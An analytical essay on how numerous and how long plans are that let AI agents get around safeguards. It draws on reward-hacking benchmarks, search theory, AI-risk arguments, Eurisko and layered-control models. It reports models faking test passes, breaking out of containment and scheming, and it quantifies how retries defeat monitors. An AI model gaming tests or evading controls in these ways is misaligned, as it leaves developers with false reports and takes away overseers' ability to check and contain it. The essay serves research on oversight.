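# How Common and How Long Are the Plans That Get Around an AI System's Safeguards?

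## What "plentiful" and "deep" mean for plans that get around safeguards

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, running code and calling other programs, and chooses each step based on the results so far. A safeguard is anything people set up to stop a system from reaching its goal in forbidden ways, such as a rule in the instructions, a withheld permission, a barrier between the agent and the network, or a check on the finished work. Safeguards have gaps, and researchers have recorded agents exploiting these gaps in coding tasks, in games and in training. Nobody has settled how common the gaps are or how many steps it takes to get through one.

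An everyday example is a developer who asks an agent to make a program pass its tests. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding jobs, describes automated tests as the only place where developers still check work that they have handed over entirely. The agent can repair the program, but it may also be able to make the tests pass while the program stays broken. Each of these is a plan, a sequence of actions that may depend on what the agent observes along the way. The repair is a compliant plan, which reaches the goal within the safeguards, while the faked pass is a circumvention plan, which reaches the goal by defeating or going around a safeguard. The plan space is the set of all plans open to a system in a given environment, and a planner is any system that generates candidate plans and selects among them.

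Both plans end with passing tests, so telling them apart takes some care. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) count a model's answer as a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole is there but fails once they remove it. The developer could do much the same by running the program against tests that the agent never saw. Both checks detect what is usually called reward hacking, which means earning the score for a task without doing the work that the score stands for. The verifier is the program that decides whether a task counts as solved, and the hack rate is the share of runs in which an agent uses a route that the experimenters count as reward hacking.

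A literal count of circumvention plans is misleading because it includes trivial variants. If an agent can fake the pass in two steps, it can also do it in two steps and an idle one, which is formally a new plan. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) reports how many solutions benchmark problems have in classical planning, a branch of AI in which the planner knows all the available actions and their effects. (The paper counts only sequences that reach the goal as plans; here a plan may also fail.) With plan length capped at a reference value for each problem, the median problem had more than a hundred plans. With a cap one and a half times as high, the median was more than a million. The programs finished the count on fewer problems at the higher cap, so the two medians cover different sets of problems, but the growth is still clear. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked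 strategy* gives another reason not to treat each variant separately, which is that a search blocked at one strategy may find a close variant that serves the goal just as well.

Plans that get around safeguards by relying on the same weaknesses in the same order are best counted as one route. Security engineers draw such chains of weaknesses as attack graphs. A route's depth is the number of steps that must all succeed for it to work.

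Circumvention plans may be numerous and short, in which case any competent search for a way to reach the goal will find them. They may be rare and long, in which case an agent will find them only through deliberate effort. Or neither may be true in general, because the number and length of the plans depend on the environment, the safeguard and the agent's means.

### Density has no value until someone names the distribution

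Density is the probability that a plan drawn from a stated distribution is a circumvention plan. The distribution has to be stated because "random" alone doesn't specify one. Suppose an environment has ten options at every step, plans run from one to eight steps, and exactly one plan, two steps long, is a circumvention plan. There are 111,111,110 possible sequences. If all are equally likely, the density is about 0.000000009, largely because nine tenths of the sequences are eight steps long and a uniform draw rarely lands on a short one. If instead each length from one to eight is equally likely and the steps are then chosen uniformly at random, the density is 1/8 × 1/100, or 0.00125, which is about 140,000 times as high. A trained planner that chooses the right option half the time at each of the two steps, and then stops, produces the circumvention plan one time in four.

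The environment is the same in all three cases, so an argument about what "most plans" are like depends heavily on how the plans are weighted. For example, Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, argues only from successful plans, sampled at random and weighted by length.

The distribution that matters for predicting what a real system will do is its proposal distribution, the probability that the system comes up with each candidate plan. Nobody can write this down for a language model, but researchers can sample from it, and the samples differ a great deal between models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the same forbidden shortcut in a set of single-player puzzle games and let twelve models play. Three models never used it, while one used it in 56.3% of its runs. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two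 models from the same family under the same protocol. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, which had further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), had a rate of 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive only. It also declines to infer a general effect of model scale from such rates, which seems right, since a hack rate reflects what a model is inclined to do as well as what it comes up with.

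### Density and the share among successful plans

Suppose an environment offers a million plans, of which ten are circumvention plans and 990 are compliant plans that reach the goal. Under a uniform draw, the density of circumvention plans is ten in a million. Their share of all successful plans is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the task becomes harder, so that only ten of the compliant plans still work, the density stays the same because no new route opened and no safeguard got weaker, but the share rises to 10/20, or 50%.

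Which quantity matters depends on how the planner works. A planner that discards failures and tries again is in effect drawing from the successful plans, and so is a training process that rewards success. For such a planner, the share of successful plans that get around safeguards matters, and that share can rise simply because honest work became harder. The result also depends on how often the planner proposes each kind of plan. If ten compliant plans and ten circumvention plans would succeed, but the planner proposes each compliant plan a hundred times as often as each circumvention plan, then circumvention makes up about 1% of its successes, not 50%.

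Speck and colleagues formally define the same kind of ratio as the number of goal-reaching plans that contain a given action, divided by the number of all goal-reaching plans. Computing it exactly belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists consider harder than counting the plans, which is itself harder than finding one. Classical planning also starts from a complete list of actions. An agent with access to a real computer has no such list, so the share in a realistic setting has to be estimated by sampling.

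There is some experimental support for the effect of difficulty. Roth and colleagues kept the planted shortcuts fixed and made three games harder in five stages, with ten runs for each combination of model, game and stage. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. This is what we would expect from the share, but a harder game may also make a model more inclined to look for help, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *SpecBench* found a similar pattern. Every model it covered could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between results on visible and held-out tests grew as tasks became more complex.

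In the extreme case, a task has no compliant plan. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification, and instructed models to follow the specification. Any pass is therefore a violation, so violations make up 100% of successful plans by design. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, passed 76% of the altered tasks that came from multi-file software projects but only 2.9% of those that came from short programming puzzles. The share was the same for both kinds of task, so it doesn't determine how often successes occur. Predicting that requires a model of the search.

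### A toy model of number and depth

Let every plan have d steps with b options at each step, and let K of the b^d possible sequences be working circumvention routes. A uniform draw hits one with probability

p = K / b^d

and the chance of at least one hit in N independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With b = 10, the model gives the following figures. In the last row, the planner picks the right option half the time at each step instead of drawing uniformly.

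| Routes (K) | Steps (d) | Chance per draw (p) | Draws (N) | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.03 | 100 | about 95% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.00000003 | 1,000,000 | about 3% |
| 3,000,000 | 8 | 0.03 | 100 | about 95% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.00000001 | 100 | about one in a million |
| 1, with guidance | 8 | 0.0039 | 100 | about 32% |

If there are three two-step routes, a hundred tries will almost certainly find at least one. If those three routes have eight steps each, a million tries will probably miss them all. But three million eight-step routes are as easy to find as three two-step ones. Each additional step divides the chance of finding a route by b, so it takes b times as many routes to make up for it. Knowing only that an environment contains "thousands of routes", or only that its routes are long, therefore isn't enough to estimate the chance of finding one.

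The second formula holds only for a single environment with one value of p. Experimenters usually pool many environments and report an average, and putting that average into the formula overestimates how often repeated search will succeed. Suppose half the environments have p = 0.06 and the other half contain no route. The average is 0.03, for which the formula predicts success in 95% of environments after 100 draws. The true figure is about 50%, and further draws add almost nothing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for repeated attempts by a language model, the formula applied to the average gives an upper bound, which real results reach only when the chance of success is the same for every problem. In the sampling logs the paper examines, attempts at the same problem were close to independent, so most of the error comes from the pooling.

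*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) shows that pooled success over many attempts follows a power law, rising much more slowly than in the toy formula, exactly when enough of the problems have a single-attempt chance of success close to zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) also distinguishes a chance of zero from a very small one. With a very small chance, unlimited attempts would eventually succeed, but no realistic budget or deadline allows enough of them. The two cases look the same from outside, so a long run of failures is weak evidence that no route exists.

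The formula can also underestimate how well a searcher does. All of these results assume that the searcher does not change its procedure between attempts, but an agent that remembers what failed can do better.

### Depth is relative to the searcher

The jump from one in a million to 32% in the table comes from guidance alone. A planner that picks the right option half the time at each of eight steps completes the route with probability (1/2)^8, or one in 256. A planner that chooses blindly completes it with probability one in a hundred million. The guided planner is about as likely to complete eight steps as a blind planner would be to complete 2.4.

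Search theory has a guarantee of the same form. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies searches through a tree of possible steps, guided by a policy that assigns a probability to each next step. For one of the paper's algorithms, the number of positions examined before reaching a solution is at most the solution's depth divided by the probability the policy gives it. For a single eight-step route with ten options per step, the bound is 800 million if steps are chosen blindly, 2,048 if the policy gives each correct step a probability of one half, and eight if the policy is perfect. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses a language model as the policy and proves a matching bound, but only for the part of the tree that the model samples. If the model never proposes the first step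 of a route, searching further through what it did sample will not find that route.

The environment can also guide an agent. If each step visibly succeeds or fails, the agent can work out the steps one at a time, in at most 8 × 10 = 80 tries. It faces the full hundred million combinations only if it gets no feedback until the end, as in the toy model. Real computers give a lot of feedback, such as error messages and file listings, which is a reason to suspect that step counts overstate the difficulty of many real routes.

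Guidance can also steer a planner away from a route. A planner that takes the right option one time in a hundred at each step, which is worse than chance, completes the eight-step route with probability 10^−16. Training a model to avoid certain moves therefore makes some routes deeper for that model without making any of them impossible. The same routes may be shallow for another model, or for the same model under different instructions.

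### A route exists, the planner finds it, the planner adopts it

The rate at which agents get around a safeguard is the product of three probabilities: that a route exists, that the planner finds it if it exists, and that the planner adopts it once found. A reported rate of 20% could mean that only a fifth of the environments have a route and agents always use it, that every environment has one but agents usually fail to notice it, or that agents always notice it and take it one time in five. Each case has a different remedy: closing the route, making it harder to find, or changing the agent's inclinations. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of such rates state, among other things, the number of independent runs, whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Without these details, a reader can hardly tell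 which factor an experiment measured.

The best way to test whether a route around a safeguard exists is elicited search, in which an agent is told to look for one. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, gave agents such instructions on 1,860 tasks, ran over 40,000 trials, and after further checks confirmed a way past the verifier in 331 tasks, or about 18%. This figure doesn't measure how often an agent with ordinary instructions would find or use those routes. It is also closer to a floor than to an estimate, since the search may have missed routes in the remaining tasks.

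*ImpossibleBench* changed the existence of workarounds and their adoption separately. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, they removed an affordance (something the environment lets the agent do, such as reading a file, running code or reaching a network). Cheating fell to nearly zero, though honest performance on the original tasks also suffered. In another comparison, they changed only the wording of the instructions, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose wording to 1% under the strictest. The agent had the same access to the tests in both conditions, so most of that drop must be in adoption. The same change lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from above 85% to 33%, which suggests that wording does not affect every model equally.

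A model's ability to find such a plan is harder to isolate. Roth and colleagues come close, because they planted a shortcut and so know that one exists. They had five models play series of ten Wordle games, with memory kept from game to game. Three of the models used the shortcut, often only after several games, and almost always used it again afterward. This looks more like delayed discovery than reluctance, since a reluctant model should also hesitate the second time, though a few losses may also have made the models more willing to use it. The other two models never used the shortcut, and we can't tell from the hack rate whether they missed it or chose not to use it.

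A model can evidently learn a way around a safeguard without using it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models directly for knowledge of how to exploit an evaluator and compared the scores with their behaviour. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored highest on the probe, at 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was below that of the other instruction-tuned models in the comparison. This result covers only one model in one environment, and the paper attributes it to safety behaviour partly suppressing the use of what the model had learned.

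A model may also adopt a route without treating it as forbidden. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), among models that display their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale, which typically presented the exploit as ordinary efficiency. Displayed reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives a model, and Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a planted file out of curiosity. "Adopts" should therefore not imply any particular intent.

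For some planners, adopting a plan is not a separate step from finding it. Bay and Yearick distinguish coverage, whether a good answer appears anywhere among many samples, from selection, whether the system returns it. A planner that has no verifier and returns its most common answer will discard a circumvention plan that turned up once in a thousand samples. A planner that returns whatever its verifier accepts will adopt that plan once it finds it, if the verifier has the flaw.

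Reinforcement learning falls in between. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured the factors separately by training a small language model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, some of which wrongly accepted certain kinds of worthless answer. Exploiting these flaws took only a single response, the shallowest plan possible. But only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model fell into any of the 14 kinds, roughly one in 9,200, and none of the kinds took hold within 300 training steps in control runs. The researchers then made such answers more common by mixing them into earlier training in different amounts. In all 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the first kind to take hold was the one with the largest product of how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone gave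 the right answer in six of those runs.

In these runs, each flaw that took hold did so only after between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. For a system in training, "at least one hit in N draws" is therefore much too low a threshold for adoption.

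## The view that such plans are numerous and close at hand

The main arguments that harmful or forbidden plans are plentiful come from writers who worry about AI systems far more capable than people. Most of these writers are concerned with catastrophes rather than problems like faked test results, so it takes some work to apply their arguments to ordinary tasks.

### A random plan that succeeds at something very hard

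In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language. A plan's chance of being drawn depends on its length, which commenters on the post took to mean that shorter plans are more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan drawn is that carrying it out would achieve some technological goal beyond present human ability, such as building a fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software). Bensinger claims that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

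Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, the goal is so hard that a successful plan usually has to gain a great deal of knowledge and technical capability, enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Such steps help with almost any goal, and writers on AI risk call them convergent instrumental strategies. Third, people are both a resource and a threat. A plan could use human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight that keep them alive, for other purposes, and people could interfere with the plan, for instance by building a rival system. In Bensinger's view, the danger comes from the task itself and doesn't require malice on anyone's part.

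This claim is about the share of successful plans that are catastrophic, rather than the share that circumvent safeguards. We can't infer from it how common catastrophic plans are among all plans, because plans that produce a working emulation at all may be extremely rare.

To apply the argument to real systems, Bensinger also has to claim that machine learning is on course to produce planners whose plans resemble random successful ones more than they resemble the plans of very clever humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. He argues that we are confident in plans because our experience is with weak plans or ones that human brains produced, and a powerful AI system's plans would be neither weak nor produced by a human brain. He doesn't think training on human text changes this, since a system can predict people well without working the way they do.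 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in the discussion that any training process amounts to random sampling from some distribution, so the argument needs to show how that distribution differs from a human's.

### A list of plans that work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a conversation that the other participant, who writes as Raemon, paraphrased and partly fictionalised. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He claims that most of the plans that might work rely on consequentialism (choosing actions for their effects on a goal) and on acquiring resources, mostly in ways that conflict with human values. He argues that this is because consequentialism takes few bits of information to specify and human values take far more.

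The dialogue contains no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a plan's weight halves with each additional bit needed to write it down. If "acquire resources" adds 10 bits to a plan, and "without damaging anything people care about" adds another 40, then plans with only the first clause outweigh plans with both by 2^40, or about a trillion to one. The exact numbers don't matter much as long as the second clause is long, but that assumes the planner has to spell out human values from scratch. If it already contains a good model of what people want, it may be able to refer to that model in a few bits, which would shrink the ratio.

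So far, Wentworth has only described the list of plans, without assuming an agent. He thinks the danger lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to look for it in an AI that decides and acts. In his argument, even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would draw its plan for curing cancer from the same list, however carefully it was trained to be honest and interpretable.

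Raemon sees two problems with reading the oracle's plans and discarding the bad ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are bad, and may have to read a very large number before reaching a good one. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan and mistakenly approves 1% of the harmful ones. If half the plans on the list are good, about 1% of the approved plans are harmful. If one plan in a million is good, the same reviewer approves roughly 10,000 harmful plans for each good one. Wentworth suspects that many people picture a list like the first, with a hundred plans of which perhaps half are reasonable. Raemon adds that training the oracle to offer only reasonable-seeming plans could make matters worse, because the plans it then offers might only seem reasonable.

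One commenter argued that nobody could write out a complete plan for a really hard goal, because the later steps depend on results that aren't known yet. The plan would have to include something that reasons about the results as they arrive, and that reasoner is what has to be safe. The commenter wasn't sure that curing cancer is hard enough for this to apply, since a lot of fast trial and error might be enough. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made the same point more generally, saying that the same argument could be made about winning at chess, where it fails, so its defenders need to say how hard a task must be before it holds.

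### What a search returns when one plan is blocked

Bensinger and Wentworth describe the plans that exist before anyone intervenes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views Raemon and Wentworth were trying to explain, discusses what happens after developers forbid one of those plans. In an Arbital article, he calls the problem "nearest unblocked strategy" and illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy.

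At first the AI organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers deduct 100 points for doing that. The AI then considers cocaine instead. They add penalties for the known drugs, and it starts thinking about how to develop a new one. They manage to stop the AI itself from forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, and then running advertisements so that people will take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to being helpful and all seems well. But it continues to improve until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and it then notices a way to alter people's brains that none of the penalties covers.

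In each round the AI chooses the option with the highest score, the programmers penalise that option and any similar ones they foresee, and the AI chooses the best of what remains. The new choice tends to resemble the old one because most of the features that made the old one score well still raise the score. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 99 and a new drug 98, while the best option the programmers would accept scores 10. Penalising heroin lowers the AI's best available score by only one point. The AI chooses the acceptable option only once penalties cover everything that scores above 10, and only until it thinks of a new option that scores higher. In this argument, "numerous" therefore means that many unblocked options score higher than the best acceptable one.

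Yudkowsky lists three preconditions:

- The system is a consequentialist, or runs some other search in which a plan similar to the blocked one can satisfy the criterion that favoured the blocked one.
- The domain is rich, meaning that the plans around the blocked one are too complicated for the developers to be sure they have described them all. Tic-tac-toe is not rich. If a program may not play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none of them is almost the centre.
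- The developers cannot specify exactly what they value in the domain. In chess they can. People can't always identify the best move, but a program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it what good play is.

The story also depends on the AI taking each penalty literally. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a blog post, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. The post proposes that the robot should treat the prohibitions as examples and work out the general rule behind them. One commenter pointed out that a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking the other merchandise is allowed. Another warned that this kind of inference fails when the unwanted rule is simpler than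 the intended one. For example, if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is often that the button was pressed. Experiments are needed to find out how well patches work in practice.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the same page. He accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that sensible developers would build a system that maximises something subject to a list of improvised penalties, because the approach looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a wide range of options. He advises having systems choose from a list of permitted strategies, not from every conceivable strategy except those on a forbidden list.

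### Eurisko and the naval wargame

A commenter on the vase post gave Eurisko as a real example of a patched AI finding nearby strategies several times. Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised and tested its own rules of thumb. Lenat had it design fleets for the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players build a space fleet on a fixed budget under more than a hundred pages of rules. Almost everything known about Eurisko's performance comes from Lenat.

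Most players in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* describes a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and a few unusual ones, such as a tiny ship too agile for normal opponents to hit. The fleet won, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

The organisers then prohibited repairs to damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. According to a companion paper by Lenat, they also stopped players from building fighters that reached the battle without a carrier, and from instantly swapping damaged ships with ships in the rear. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat claims in the companion paper that the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. If he is right, this is what the plentiful view would predict,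 but he gives no count and describes only one of the new loopholes.

Housman's (1982) draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, provides some independent evidence about the rule changes. It proposes dropping repairs from tournament play and giving attackers some chance of hitting any ship, which fits Lenat's account. But many of its 15 proposals deal with other problems, such as unlimited missiles and games that ran for more than 400 rounds without a result. Because it is a draft and Housman had tried the changes only in consolation rounds, it can't show which of them the organisers adopted. It does suggest that the organisers were fixing many faults in the game, not just blocking one player's strategy.

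The second fleet was also probably not the closest design to the first that the new rules allowed. Most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Lenat reports that the new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but that most of Eurisko's general rules of thumb still worked, including one to prefer solutions that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat said the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, and that a week would not have been long enough in the first year. Experience from the first search made the second much faster, even though it produced a quite different fleet. This supports the view that the game had many loopholes, but not that they were close together.

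The loopholes were also hard to find the first time. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and Lenat thought neither a systematic nor a random search was likely to succeed. By the time he wrote, Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the problem. He also went through its results every morning, removing bad ideas and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. But some human players seem to have been finding designs of the same general kind. A similar, if less extreme, fleet took second place in 1981, and Housman wrote that "Rocks", not sleek "Star Destroyers", had won the first year's tournaments, with nuclear missiles as the best weapon.

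A more serious limit of the analogy is that Eurisko's fleets were legal. The program used the rules to constrain its designs and discarded illegal fleets before simulating any battles. The rules explicitly permitted even the manoeuvre of swapping damaged ships for fresh ones. Lenat won the tournament within the rules, so his fleets got around the organisers' idea of what a fleet should look like. An agent that gets past a withheld permission or a barrier, by contrast, does something forbidden. Eurisko therefore gives some support to the view that a long set of written rules leaves room for solutions its writers never imagined, but it is no evidence about how easily a search gets through a barrier.

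A minor episode inside the program comes closer to circumvention. Johnson reports that Lenat once noticed a new rule of thumb whose value rating kept rising even though it did no useful work. It had gained its rating by taking credit for highly rated ideas that already existed. This was reward hacking in the usual sense, and it took few steps, but it is a single anecdote.

### From extreme goals to ordinary tasks

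Even if most plans for achieving an extreme goal are dangerous, we need several more premises to conclude that an agent with some failing tests to fix has a short way around its safeguards.

One assumption behind this view is that the safeguard has a flaw that the agent's affordances let it reach. The sampled-plan argument doesn't support this assumption, because the danger it describes comes from capability and resources, not from defects in any particular safeguard. Elsewhere in the same post, Bensinger argues that complex software tends to go wrong in dozens of unexpected ways, and that secure software has almost always lagged far behind insecure software. That is a much better reason to expect flaws, but it is a claim about engineering and doesn't depend on the argument about random plans.

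For this view to hold, circumvention plans must also be short, and we can't infer their length from their share of successful plans. Every plan for a brain emulation, including the dangerous ones, might take millions of steps. For ordinary tasks, we need to compare the length of the circumvention plans with that of the compliant ones. Suppose each additional step divides a plan's weight by ten, and a task has 990 compliant plans of five steps each. A single circumvention plan of two steps then has about as much weight as all 990 together, so its share is about 50%. If it takes eight steps instead, its share is about one in a million. Bensinger's reasons for expecting danger don't establish which case we are in.

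Gathering resources helps an agent most when success is otherwise unlikely. If the honest plan works 99% of the time, extra resources can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point. One commenter who defended Wentworth's argument accepted that someone with enough resources and a visible path to the solution will just solve the problem, though he thought this rarely applies to anything worth doing. An agent that gets around a safeguard in an ordinary task usually does so to save work. Faking a test result, for example, gives the agent no power, but it may take much less work than repairing the program.

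Wentworth's point about bits may even reverse for many safeguards, because they take much less information to specify than human values do. "Do not edit the tests" is one short sentence, and most ways of repairing a program already comply with it. A plan to circumvent this safeguard needs extra information, namely where the flaw is. Wentworth's point applies again when a safeguard stands in for something complicated, as when a set of tests stands in for "software that does what the customer needs". The developers then cannot specify exactly what they value, which is the third of Yudkowsky's preconditions, and we should expect gaps between what the tests check and what the customer wants.

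Of the three arguments, the one from nearest unblocked strategy comes closest to supporting the claim about ordinary tasks. If a search has found one short route in a rich domain, there are probably others like it that are about as short. But the argument assumes that the search has already found one, so it gives no reason to expect a first route.

Finally, the system has to propose the plan. A plan can have a high weight in a length-weighted draw even though a particular model hardly ever suggests it, as with the one-response exploits in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's experiment.

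The claim about ordinary tasks doesn't depend on the claim about extreme goals either. Short ways of faking a test result could be common even if Bensinger is wrong about brain emulation, since they require neither resources nor power over anyone. Hack rates in coding tasks, high or low, would therefore be weak evidence about his argument, which he limits to goals beyond human ability.

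## The view that such plans are rare and long

The opposite view is that circumvention plans are rare and long. An agent may have to find a weakness, exploit it, keep the access this gives, and finish before anyone intervenes. A planner that learned from ordinary work may seldom think of trying this, and if it only needs a plan that is good enough, it may find an honest one first.

### Several things have to go right

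Suppose a route has five stages and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each one. If the stages are independent, the agent completes the route with probability 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. This is the usual reasoning behind layered security, where five layers that each stop half of the attempts reaching them together stop about 97%.

That figure covers a single attempt. If failure costs nothing and the agent can start again, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)^20, or about 47%. Other chains respond differently to retries:

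| Stages | Chance of passing each | One attempt | 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The chance of eventual success therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt ends the run. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the agent shut down for good with probability c, then an agent with no other limit on its attempts eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)c). For the five-stage route, this is 24% if one failure in ten ends the run, 6% if half of them do, and the original 3.1% if they all do. Even a monitor that misses nine failures out of ten therefore prevents about three quarters of the eventual successes.

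Retries help even more if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that can repeat a failed stage without starting over needs ten tries on average to pass all five stages, and 20 tries are enough 99.4% of the time. If the agent has to start over after each failure, 20 attempts take about 39 tries at individual stages, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 47%.

Real retries are rarely independent. *Mastermind* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, 200 tasks that involved reproducing software vulnerabilities. The model solved 23.5% of them in a single attempt and 63.0% with eight separate attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would have solved about 88%. Part of the gap must exist because some tasks were harder than others, but the paper also found that later attempts increasingly reused similar strategies.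 Revising the strategy after each failure worked better than adding more separate attempts.

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a chain model after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its five stages are reward hacking, escape from containment, usable access, persistence and failure of detection. They simulated 100,000 runs for each set of controls. All five stages occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls and in 0.3% of runs with strong controls at every layer.

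The researchers assumed the model's inputs rather than measuring them, and they warn against reading the percentages as real-world frequencies. They varied every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction, and layered controls came out best in all 300 variations. That makes the ranking more credible, but they didn't vary the model's structure, including the rule that an agent gets one try at each stage. If an agent could go through the chain 20 times, the same inputs would allow a success rate of up to about 40% under weak controls and 6% under layered ones.

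Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that a single misconfiguration might weaken several layers at once, which they don't capture because they treat the stages as largely independent. Suppose half of all environments are badly configured, so that an agent passes each of five stages 90% of the time, and the other half are well configured, so that it passes each stage 10% of the time. The average is still 50% per stage, but the agent completes the route in about 30% of single attempts, compared with 3.1% if the stages were independent.

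A chain also magnifies any improvement in the agent. An agent that passes each of five stages 40% of the time completes the route about 1% of the time. If its chance at each stage doubles, it completes the route about 33% of the time. The Ozer model's equations show the same effect. With the other inputs at their averages for weak controls, raising the agent's capability from 0.3 to 0.9 (on a scale from zero to one) less than doubles the probability of any stage, but raises the probability of passing all five from about 0.5% to 5.7%. The conjunction argument is therefore a good reason to expect few successes from a weak agent, but a much poorer one if the agent is improving at every stage at once.

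### What a trained planner proposes

A trained planner doesn't try plans in proportion to how many there are, and an agent can't complete a plan it never tries. Quintin Pope, who objected to Bensinger's random draw, made a broader case against such reasoning with fellow AI researcher Nora Belrose in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their case is about how models are trained rather than how plans are chosen, so we have to be careful about what carries over.

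Those who hold this view dispute an argument by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme and earn high reward, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do as well. He concluded that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

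Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in which a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and virtually all functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to most of the others. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that has memorised its examples and cannot add. But trained networks do generalise to new problems, even though bad networks are within reach. Researchers who deliberately looked for networks that fit the examples and fail on everything else found them, usually close to the good networks that ordinary training produces.

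Belrose and Pope claim that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have reason to favour some of them. The probability we get then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, we can give any event a 50% chance by listing only two possibilities, that it happens and that it doesn't.

Carlsmith replied that counting is still reasonable when we know little else. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. The city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob once went golfing shouldn't change our minds much about the restaurant. Similarly, finding that training doesn't favour memorisation is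 weak evidence about scheming unless we can say what training does favour and show that this excludes schemers. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence of what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

Some of this applies to plans, since an environment may contain many circumvention plans that an agent hardly ever proposes. Carlsmith's reply applies too. If we know nothing about the agent, the number of such plans is some evidence of how likely it is to propose one. But we can usually run the agent many times on the same task and record what it proposes, and after a few hundred runs the number of possible plans hardly matters.

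The evidence from generalisation doesn't apply to plans that get around safeguards. The addition example shows that training finds functions that work on new problems, but it doesn't show whether a planner will notice a flaw in a test. Noticing a flaw may itself be a case of applying general knowledge to a new problem. Belrose and Pope also don't show that circumvention plans are few. Their argument removes a reason to expect an agent to choose such plans, but doesn't give a reason to expect that it won't.

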